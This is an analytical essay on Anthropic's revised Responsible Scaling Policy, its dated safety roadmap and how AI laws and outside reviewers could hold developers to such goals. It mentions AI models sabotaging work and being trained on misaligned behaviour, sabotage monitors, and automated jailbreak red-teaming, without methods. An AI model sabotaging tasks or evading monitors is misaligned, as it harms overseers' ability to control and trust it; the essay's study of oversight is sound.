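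In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it now thought the evidence was too weak for that. Some future safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had described its highest security level as "currently not possible".

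Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more worried about incentives. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that Anthropic's own policy would have required a pause or a slowdown if the company had declared that a model crossed the next threshold. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, so he isn't neutral, but he describes a real weakness of preconditions, which is that the people who decide whether the condition applies are often the people who would have to stop work.

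Version 3.0 does still contain some conditional promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

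These promises are conditional, and Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold. The promises also don't cover the case where a close competitor has worse safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called that the most likely scenario and presumed that Anthropic would go ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. That was true under any version of the policy, and it gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to.

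### Criticism of the change

Mowshowitz described the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He objected most to the lack of any gate before a release. Under the new rules, Anthropic argues that a model is safe enough and then judges its own argument, and he thought a company could always convince itself if the release mattered enough. He also worried that Anthropic would stop maintaining the practical ability to pause. He thought the company had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

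Karnofsky replies that the old promise was never worth much. He doesn't believe a policy like this would make any frontier developer pause unilaterally for long, so he sees little harm in admitting it. He also thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he once thought. If a company guesses wrong about the future, a policy it wrote two years earlier can require its safety staff to spend time on the wrong problem.

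Williams and Freund were "rather negative" at first but became more positive as they studied the details. Openly dropping the promise seemed better to them than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using the exception when the time came. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise would have drawn far more attention than admitting in a report that the risks were high. They also feared that other developers would copy the weaker commitments but not the roadmap.

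The most practical suggestion was for Anthropic to commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. After OpenAI's compute pledge, readers would want Anthropic to report regularly on any such minimum.

METR criticized the quality of Anthropic's self-assessment, which matters more now that so little else constrains the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of the first Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

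### How the roadmap is supposed to work

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February and left the roadmap's rules alone. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July:

- All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, receive the full roadmap. The public gets a redacted version.
- Anthropic reports whether it has achieved each goal, sets new goals when it has, and keeps old versions online.
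- Anthropic may change a goal, but will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve them.
- Each Risk Report must cover changes to the roadmap and any goals that Anthropic failed to meet.

These rules require much the same as IFRS S2 does on progress and revisions. The roadmap is more timely than a typical climate report because Anthropic logs changes as it makes them, so readers don't have to wait for an annual report. Anthropic also archives the earlier wording of each goal, so anyone can check its description of a change against the change itself.

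The rule against weakening goals is harder to apply because a company can present almost any missed goal as a change of priorities. Companies seldom miss a goal purely because they can't do the work. More often, they could have done it with more people but assigned those people to something else.

Anthropic wants the goals to act as a "forcing function", meaning a public deadline that makes busy teams cooperate. Karnofsky gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. To defend against them, Anthropic needed researchers to build filters, engineers to run them efficiently, and other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. These people had different managers and different views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes the old policy got them to work together, though he is "pretty uncertain" whether the result justified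 the effort.

The old policy was backed by the threat of a pause, while the roadmap relies on embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews. Karnofsky admits that these incentives are weaker but hopes that more realistic goals will compensate. As an analogy, he says he runs faster when trying to beat his personal best than when trying to set a world record. He calls it an open question whether the roadmap will be as powerful as the commitments it replaced.

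### What happened to the goals

The table combines the change log on the roadmap page (Anthropic, 2026) with the older wording in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). As of 24 November 2026, the latest entries were dated 19 October.

| Goal | Original date | Revisions | Outcome | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Replaced on 2 April by the next two goals | Completed, logged 2 April | It had chosen two projects and started work |
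| Phase 1 of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved on 5 May to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" | It moved resources to general security work |
| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed in October | Achieved | The prototype runs on live systems |
| Internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed 29 March, with no successor goal | Other internal processes would keep the work moving |
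| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Completed, logged 8 July | Its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal |
| Uphold Claude's constitution (alignment) | 1 October 2026 | Publication rule reworded 10 July | Retired 19 October | It is reconsidering which alignment goals are most effective |
| Internal red-teaming that outperforms outside testers | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October | Its system passed the test set in February |
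| Fully automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None logged | Open | |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of AI development | 1 January 2027 | None logged | Open | |
| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Widened 19 October | Open | It is building more of its own data centres |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Set 19 October | Open | |
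| Policy proposal on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Set 19 October | Open | |

Anthropic attached confidence levels to four of the five original goals it has closed. It was highly confident of finishing the data-retention report and launching the security projects, and it did both roughly on time. These were small first steps, so the results are weak evidence about its judgement. It was only moderately confident of meeting the red-teaming goal and finished nearly three months early. After a few more years of forecasts and results, readers could work out how much weight to give the company's forecasts, especially if it replaced words like "moderate" with percentages.

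### The security project that slipped

The research environment was a small-scale trial of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and tight physical controls. It was intended partly to find out how much these measures would slow staff down. The first phase, due on 15 May, called for an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

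Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September to put the resources into its broader security goal, which it said would improve safety more than its original order of work. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two, when powerful AI might arrive.

Anthropic handled this revision as it should have, announcing it before the deadline, giving a new date and a reason, and mentioning bad news about the project's prospects. The reason is plausible, since Karnofsky had written in February that the old policy might have caused Anthropic to neglect ordinary security in favour of a few special measures. But an outsider can't tell whether the company chose the better project or didn't have enough security engineers for both. A transition plan would have listed staffing as a dependency from the start.

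In October Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had gone beyond an inventory by building prototype environments and running work in them, but it had done little on physical security, part of the original description, because it put other work first. The log entry gives no costs or timelines. Anthropic now plans to run some of its models in isolated environments soon, so it may have become more optimistic about the idea, but it hasn't directly revisited the doubts it expressed in May.

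The second project is easier to assess. Anthropic wanted a way to check that an output came from a particular set of model weights, which would help it notice if someone had secretly altered a model. It built a prototype that runs on its live systems, and reports finding one harmless glitch through related work.

### Data retention and red-teaming

Anthropic promises some customers that it won't keep their data. This protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. The roadmap goal was to write an internal report on the problem and then, within six weeks, either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. Anthropic finished the report on 29 March and announced on 5 May that it would not set a new goal.

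Anthropic met the literal terms of the goal on both counts. It explained that it had begun a major project on data retention and didn't need a public deadline to keep the project moving. That makes sense if the roadmap exists only to motivate staff, but it doesn't serve outside readers. A project that Anthropic considers important enough to push through by other means is no longer in the one document that would have let them follow it. Anthropic has promised to publish something about its thinking but has not given a date. The IFRS S2 rules on progress would not let a company stop reporting on a disclosed plan because its managers no longer found the plan motivating.

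The red-teaming goal is the roadmap's clearest success. Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty that paid hundreds of outside participants to look for jailbreaks. In February, it set a goal of matching or beating their combined efforts with an internal method. It said in advance that it would judge this by comparing the two sets of findings.

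By October Anthropic had built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from the bounty, against three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied it in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

Because Anthropic named the comparison eight months earlier, it couldn't pick a flattering one afterwards. But the February test, whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", is a matter of judgement. The goal also covered both chemical and biological weapons, while the published results cover only biological ones. Even so, 23 wins out of 24 leaves little doubt about which side did better on those questions. Anthropic plans to publish more detail.

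### The retired alignment goal

Claude's constitution is a public document in which Anthropic sets out the character and principles it wants its models to have. The roadmap goal, due on 1 October, was to make the company's checks on whether Claude lives up to it more complete and systematic. On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal and reported on each part:

- It had kept the public constitution up to date.
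- Its alignment assessments now measure how well models follow the constitution, and evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, appears in all its recent system cards.
- It had tested its arguments about alignment on deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended".
- It had run a check on a sample of its training data, found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running the check routinely.

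This account is candid but has no overall grade. The archive lists the other closed goals as "completed" and this one as "retired". Anthropic promised in February to "thoroughly red-team" its alignment arguments and then did less than it intended, so on an ordinary reading it missed part of the goal.

Anthropic had been highly confident about the parts of its assessments that didn't involve interpretability and only moderately confident about the parts that did. Interpretability seems to have gone well, while the testing that fell short appears to be among the parts it was highly confident about. Anthropic had warned in February that its exercises up to then were too limited to count as thorough. The problem may have been a lack of time or staff more than a lack of scientific progress, though Anthropic hasn't said.

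Dropping the training-data check is harder to judge. A second check is not worth running if it always agrees with the first. But Mowshowitz's review of the August Risk Report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several training problems that Anthropic disclosed there, including a production training run that directly trained on misaligned behaviour. Readers would want to know whether the check had covered that data. If it had and found nothing new, the existing reviews may already have caught the problem, or both may have missed it.

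Anthropic had also changed this goal earlier, in July. It had originally promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". The July edit, which Anthropic called a clarification, changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version. On a natural reading, the 90 days start later under the new wording. If Anthropic rewrote the constitution on 1 January and deployed the first model trained on it on 1 June, the old wording would require publication by about the start of April, and the new wording by the end of August. The new rule is clearer, and there are good reasons not to publish a draft that no deployed model uses, but it still gives Anthropic more time. Readers can see this only because the archive keeps both versions.

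### The goals that remain

None of the five open goals is an alignment goal. The monitoring goal comes closest, since Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its important AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by models as well as people. Anthropic also says it will keep updating the public constitution under the 90-day rule and publish more about its thinking on alignment "in the future".

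The policy describes roadmaps as setting out concrete plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, but alignment now has no dated goal. Anthropic might reply that its alignment assessments have become routine, and that a public deadline for something it already does would achieve nothing. That would be a fair defence of retiring the old goal, but it doesn't explain the lack of a new one. Good alignment goals may be very hard to write, since Anthropic can't score alignment question by question as it did with jailbreak findings.

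Some of the remaining goals will also be hard to mark as met or missed. Anthropic describes the monitoring goal as "moving toward" its target state, so almost any progress by January could count. The company-wide security goal requires a "strong majority" of a list of improvements and is due some months after Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate much of its own research. The goal of publishing a proposal on the pace of AI development is instead too easy to meet, because Anthropic can satisfy it by explaining why it hasn't published one.

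### Missed goals and the Risk Reports

Anthropic must also report changed and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which gives it a second chance to be open about them, but this can take months. The first report came out in February, alongside the new policy, and referred readers to the roadmap for the company's plans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the second appeared on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. That period includes the delayed security project, the decision on data retention and the reworded constitution rule, but it ends three months before Anthropic retired the alignment goal. Reports are due every three to six months, so the next should appear by mid-February 2027, and readers might wait four months for a fuller account of why Anthropic retired the goal.

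Anthropic has been willing to publish embarrassing information in these reports. In August it disclosed that contractors had held 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months while the bioweapon filters were off, and it gave itself a worse safety verdict than it had in February. Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be worth much, but he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to. He added that this assumes the company isn't leaving out the most damaging information.

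These disclosures support Karnofsky's argument that a company will be more honest about risk when honesty doesn't automatically force it to stop. They are weaker evidence that it will be equally frank about its own missed deadlines. METR has reviewed sections of both reports, but those reviews cover automated research and misalignment, not Anthropic's progress on its goals.

### What Anthropic decides for itself

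Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The choice of goals probably matters most. Karnofsky says that for each goal, his team asked who would have to be involved, whether those people thought it was doable, and when Anthropic might regret having promised it. Under the old policy, the company had worked backwards from what would keep the risk low. He considers the two approaches incompatible.

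A climate plan written this way would drop the 1.5°C pathway and set targets based on what managers thought they could deliver. Managers would probably meet more of their targets, but readers would know less about whether meeting them was enough. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry partly address this problem, because readers can compare what Anthropic says is necessary with what it has scheduled. However, the recommendations have no dates, and Anthropic expects them to change significantly.

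Anthropic has graded itself fairly honestly so far. It volunteered most of the shortcomings described here, including the neglected physical security work and the limited testing of its alignment arguments. But it has not said that it missed any goal. Its verdicts run from "completed" through "broadly achieved" to "retired", and the favorable grades would be easier to trust if the scale included one for failure. A simple fix would be to state, when setting each goal, what result would count as failure.

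Redactions are the hardest part for outsiders to assess. Anthropic removes details from the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable for a document largely about security. Since July its policy has required it to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report, and outside reviewers may comment on whether the redactions are justified, but the roadmap has only a general note that it has been redacted. A public reader therefore can't tell whether a missing detail is a sensitive technical point or the measure that would show a goal had slipped. Anthropic's employees see the full version, so for now they are better placed than anyone outside the company to notice if the public log is wrong, and they can report breaches of the policy through an anonymous channel.

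## What AI law requires developers to say about the future

None of the main AI laws in the EU, California and New York requires a developer to publish a dated plan for its safety work. The EU comes closest, because developers that follow its code of practice have to forecast when their models will reach the next level of danger and describe the safeguards they intend to add. But they give these details to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary. The two state laws mostly require developers to describe their current policies and risks.

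Goals like the ones in Anthropic's roadmap are therefore voluntary. A developer can still face legal action for misleading people about them, and that risk has been greater for Anthropic since it listed its shares in November 2026.

### Forecasts under the EU code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties. The Commission calls the code "a voluntary tool", so developers can show compliance in other ways. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) listed 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and gave 2 August 2026 as the start of full enforcement. Under the Act, the Commission can fine developers of models with systemic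 risk up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides the main risks into measurable tiers, much like capability thresholds. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do now. For each of these risks, the developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts it made with other developers. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) included a heading for these estimates in its template framework for developers.

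The framework also describes, at a high level, the safeguards each tier would require. A reader who knows both the expected dates and the required safeguards can work out a deadline that the developer never set. Suppose a developer expects to reach the next tier for sabotage between March and September 2027, and says a model at that tier needs a monitor that catches 95% of sabotage attempts. The monitor then has to be ready by about March. If it catches only 70% in January, the regulator has good reason to ask what the developer plans to do.

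Signatories also write a report on each model, which they generally update at least every six months for their most capable models. Three parts of it look ahead:

- how the developer intends to develop the model further over the next six months
- how future models may differ from current ones in what they can do and how they tend to behave
- any new or substantially updated safeguards it intends to add for those models

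A fourth requirement deals with failed assumptions, and does so better than IFRS S2. The developer has to explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the developer should normally update the report. For example, a developer that argues its model is safe because people can read its reasoning would have to list the loss of readable reasoning as a condition, and revisit the argument if that happened.

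The code is weaker on following up earlier plans. A developer has to log how and why it changed its report, but the code does not expressly require it to say whether it delivered the safeguards it had planned six months before. IFRS S2 does require companies to report progress on plans they disclosed earlier. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, could check this itself, since it would have both reports. But the code treats information about future developments as "subject to change", so dropping a safeguard would not breach the code merely because the developer had planned it.

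### Who sees the EU forecasts

The AI Office gets the full framework within five business days after the developer approves it. It normally gets the model report by the time the model goes on the market, and the only redactions allowed are those that national security law requires.

The public gets much less information. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and can remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken their safeguards. The published summary of a model report must cover the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards already in place, but the code does not specifically require it to include planned safeguards. The summary of a framework need not include the forecast dates.

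There is a good case for keeping forecasts confidential, because a developer can be more frank about when it expects a dangerous ability if competitors and attackers won't read the answer. But the regulator needs people who can judge the forecasts, or a developer could submit an unrealistic one and never be questioned about it. The experts who led the drafting doubted that the AI Office had such people. In a July 2025 statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that it was "nobody's job" at the office to track the frontier of AI and think about what it meant for the office's work. They wanted a dedicated foresight unit and a safety team of 100.

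### What California and New York require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment brought the act close to California's law.

The table draws on the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). The New York entries on reports and penalties come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which is the amendment as its sponsor introduced it in January.

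| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Material change to the framework | New version and a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
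| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The ten topics include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and protection against theft of model weights. All ten concern how the developer works. A developer could cover them all without saying what safety research it hopes to finish next year or when it expects to cross a threshold. The summaries sent to the state cover risk assessments, and both states exempt them from public records laws.

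These duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model trained with fewer operations is not covered, however capable it is. For the smallest company covered, a $1 million penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. In both states, only the attorney general can sue over these violations.

The rule on changes currently covers only the framework. It would be useful for safety plans if it also covered dated goals, because a developer that moved a deadline would then have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

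New York may be able to go further without a new law. The amendment lets the state office in charge add reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency, such as "sharing plans and protocols". The phrase could mean that developers must share their plans, or it could refer to plans for sharing information after an incident. Under either reading, the office could try to require dated safety plans, because the list of examples isn't exhaustive. Developers would probably argue that such a requirement goes beyond filling in the details of the act.

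### Whether a missed goal is a false statement

Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models or about how the developer manages that risk. They exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose a developer announces in January 2027 that its monitor will catch 95% of sabotage attempts by July, and the monitor reaches only 70%. The target is probably a statement about managing catastrophic risk, but missing it doesn't make the January statement false. If the developer had sensible grounds for the target and meant to pursue it, the attorney general would have a very weak case.

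The case would be stronger if the developer's researchers had said in January that 80% was the most they could hope for. It would be stronger still if the developer had written in June, after seeing the 70% result, that the project was on track, because that is a claim about the present. A misleading progress report is probably a bigger legal risk than an over-optimistic target.

The exception requires the statement to be reasonable as well as sincere. In that respect it resembles the "reasonable grounds" test in the Santos case. A developer that sincerely believed in a target but had done no work to support it couldn't rely on the exception, though the attorney general would still have to show that the target was false or misleading.

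A developer could also be penalized for failing to follow its own framework, since both states require large developers to comply with theirs. If the developer had promised the 95% monitor by July in its framework, missing the date could be a violation even if it hadn't misled anyone. This gives developers a strong reason to keep dated promises out of their frameworks.

Saying nothing about a missed voluntary goal is safer for a developer than announcing it, and neither law requires an announcement. A target could therefore disappear, as many of the corporate climate targets due in 2020 did.

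### Why Anthropic's compliance document is separate

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic said this framework would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy, to which the roadmap belongs, would remain "our voluntary safety policy".

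If the roadmap is outside the legal framework, Anthropic has no duty under these laws to comply with the roadmap's goals or to justify changes to them within 30 days. When it retired its alignment goal in October, it explained the decision because its own policy called for openness. Future management could stop keeping the log, and neither state could use the framework rules to make the company resume it.

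The general ban on false statements should still apply to the roadmap, because it isn't limited to any one document. If Anthropic claimed to have finished a safeguard against catastrophic misuse when it hadn't, it couldn't defend itself by calling the roadmap voluntary. The ban is less likely to cover statements about a goal such as publishing a policy proposal, which has little to do with the risk from Anthropic's own models.

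The label might not determine whether the framework rules apply either. California defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. An attorney general could argue that parts of the Responsible Scaling Policy fit that definition whatever Anthropic calls them. The argument is harder to make for the roadmap, since a list of goals isn't much like a protocol.

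Anthropic has reasonable grounds for the split. Its policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the very worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence, while California's definition includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Anthropic also wants to keep the policy focused on its main safety measures. And the company would probably set fewer and easier roadmap goals if every goal carried a possible penalty.

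The most informative document about Anthropic's future work is also one of the least enforceable. When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it said the law would ensure that developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". That holds for the practices the law covers, but the law doesn't mention the dated goals that Anthropic began publishing two months later.

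The legal duties can also be stronger than the voluntary ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the language about keeping risks acceptable from its own policy. But as a signatory of the EU code, it still commits to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic sets the criteria for that decision, but it has to justify them to the AI Office.

### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

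Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a share offering, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Investors who lose money can now sue over misleading public statements, including some about safety.

The rules are strictest for the offering itself. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements made outside the offering documents, investors usually rely on Rule 10b-5 and have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

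Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. These include management's plans and objectives for future operations, so a dated safety goal should normally qualify. The act protects a listed company from private lawsuits over such a statement if the company labels it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, the company is protected unless the investor proves that the company knew the statement was false.

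The protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, statements by companies not yet subject to public reporting rules, or claims about the present, such as "our monitor now catches 95%". It also doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from bringing its own case.

A dated safety goal in a prospectus would therefore lack the statutory protection it would have in a later annual report. Courts can still protect forecasts that came with specific warnings, under the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court also held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't untrue just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. Even so, a careful lawyer would want a prospectus to describe safety commitments in general terms, without dates.

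Anthropic set the two newest goals in its roadmap on 19 October, a month before its shares began trading, so the safe harbour probably doesn't cover the original statements. If Anthropic repeats or updates them as a listed company, it can add warnings and claim the protection.

Securities law doesn't help much if a missed safety goal doesn't hurt shareholders, because an investor has to show that the misleading statement was material and, in a Rule 10b-5 case, that it caused a loss. It works better when a safety problem threatens revenue. Listed companies have to discuss known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their results, so a listed developer that expected unfinished safety work to delay a major product might have to tell investors.

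Anthropic has another duty because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires such a company to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and facts about whether the company has met those objectives. These requirements are close to the target and progress rules in IFRS S2. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, doesn't have to set dates, and could report only once every two years, during which Anthropic might release several generations of models.

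### Federal proposals

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
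- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of these main provisions would require a developer to publish a dated safety plan. They would work more like preconditions, because a developer might have to satisfy the government before going ahead. That could do more for safety than a published schedule, since a developer that fell behind on its safety work might have to wait. But the public still wouldn't know what safety work the developer had planned or whether that work was late.

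A regulator with the power to approve models could require a safety plan as part of an application, and evaluators inside a company could learn whether it was following its plan. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would not start for another 18 months. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could require plans first.

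## Who could check progress, and how

Suppose a developer announces in July 2027 that its monitor caught 95% of the sabotage attempts in its test set, as it had promised. An outside checker could test three things, each requiring different evidence: whether the monitor scored 95%, whether that score meets the milestone as the developer originally wrote it, and whether a monitor that good is enough for the models the developer is about to build.

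| What the checker tests | For the invented steelmaker | For the AI developer | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported facts | Are emissions really 6% below the 2025 level? | Did the monitor really catch 95%? | Meter readings and fuel invoices, or the raw test results and a chance to rerun the test |
| The milestone | Was the hydrogen furnace running by the end of 2030? | Did the monitor reach 95% on the promised test by the promised date? | The original wording and a reliable result |
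| Adequacy of the plan | Is an 80% cut by 2040 enough? | Is 95% enough for the next model? | Expertise, an outside benchmark and some knowledge of what is coming |

An accountant with access to the company's records could do much of the checking of reported facts without having any opinion about AI. Once the facts are reliable, anyone can check whether a precisely worded milestone has been met, but checking a vague one requires judgement. When Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved" its goal for a secure research environment, despite doing little of the physical security work, a checker would have had to decide how much that work mattered.

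Adequacy is the hardest of the three to judge. A developer could report its results honestly and meet every milestone on time even if its plan fell far short of the safety measures its models need.

### How outsiders check climate plans

Companies usually get their emissions figures checked through assurance, in which an independent professional tests reported information against a standard. Assurance has two levels. In *limited assurance*, the assurer mainly questions staff and looks for figures that don't make sense, then reports finding nothing to suggest that the figures are materially wrong. In *reasonable assurance*, the level expected in an audit of financial accounts, the assurer does much more testing and states that the figures are right in all material respects.

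If the steelmaker reported a 6% cut in emissions, an assurer giving limited assurance might compare the cut with the fall in steel output and ask about any mismatch. An assurer giving reasonable assurance would probably also trace a sample of coke deliveries back to the invoices and examine how the company stops people from entering wrong numbers.

Assurance works best on claims about the past. An accountant can check whether a company had a reasonable basis for its 2040 forecast, but can't confirm that the forecast will come true. Readers of an assured transition plan may therefore learn that the company described its plan accurately, but not whether the plan is any good.

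Third-party validation fills part of that gap. The Science Based Targets initiative tests whether a company's target is adequate by comparing it with a pathway for limiting global warming. It can do this only where a suitable pathway exists, as National Grid found with heating. Approval covers only the target, so a company can have an approved target and no budget for meeting it.

Outside ratings cover more of the plan. The Transition Pathway Initiative, which investors set up, uses companies' public disclosures to rate how well they manage climate risk on a scale from 0 to 5. It separately compares their emissions with benchmarks for their sector. CDP, the nonprofit whose data Lu's team used, sends companies a questionnaire and grades their answers from A to D-, with an F for companies that don't provide enough information. Both can compare hundreds of companies, but they depend heavily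 on what those companies disclose.

*Combining AI and domain expertise to assess corporate climate transition disclosures* draws 64 indicators from 28 existing frameworks and presents a tool that uses a language model to search company reports for each one. The researchers applied it to 143 companies on the Climate Action 100+ list of heavy emitters. The average company disclosed 23 of the 64 indicators, and the best disclosed 43.

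Companies disclosed targets more readily than the actions they would take to meet them. They reported emissions from their own operations relatively well, but said much less about carbon offsets or their work with suppliers. Few gave a robust account of how their plans would fare under different climate outcomes. The Transition Plan Taskforce dropped a similar sensitivity analysis from its draft, and companies rarely seem to volunteer one.

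The researchers also tested the tool with 26 institutions, including investors and financial regulators, which made 396 assessments of its answers. Although 81% of participants found its summaries accurate, their feedback showed that it sometimes left out critical information. The researchers warn that people still need to verify the results. A tool like this could quickly show whether an AI developer's safety plan has milestones, but not whether the developer has met them.

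### Ratings of AI safety frameworks

Similar ratings exist for AI, but raters have mostly scored safety frameworks because few developers have published anything like a dated plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance.

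Scores for each criterion range from 0%, if the framework never mentions it, to 100%, if the framework meets the highest standard. A firm promise scores higher than wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored every framework on the first three groups of criteria, a second scored governance, and two others reviewed all the scores. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a developer that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

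The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. To estimate what was already achievable, the researchers combined the highest score any company had earned on each criterion, which gave 54%.

This is a useful benchmark because a company can't easily call a practice impossible when a competitor has already committed to it. But it measures only what the industry has promised so far. If all twelve companies had neglected the same problem, the combined score would understate what they could achieve. Something like this happened with unknown risks, where no company scored above 10% on looking for new kinds of danger.

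The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best practices would give a score of 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Companies could fix much of this without scientific progress, since other industries have had internal auditors for decades.

The researchers acknowledge that they scored the text of each framework and did not check whether companies followed it. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. They also didn't test whether a process was well designed, so a company could earn points for a capability threshold that was far too high. They disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic's scores are out of date because they cover the version of its policy that it replaced in February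 2026.

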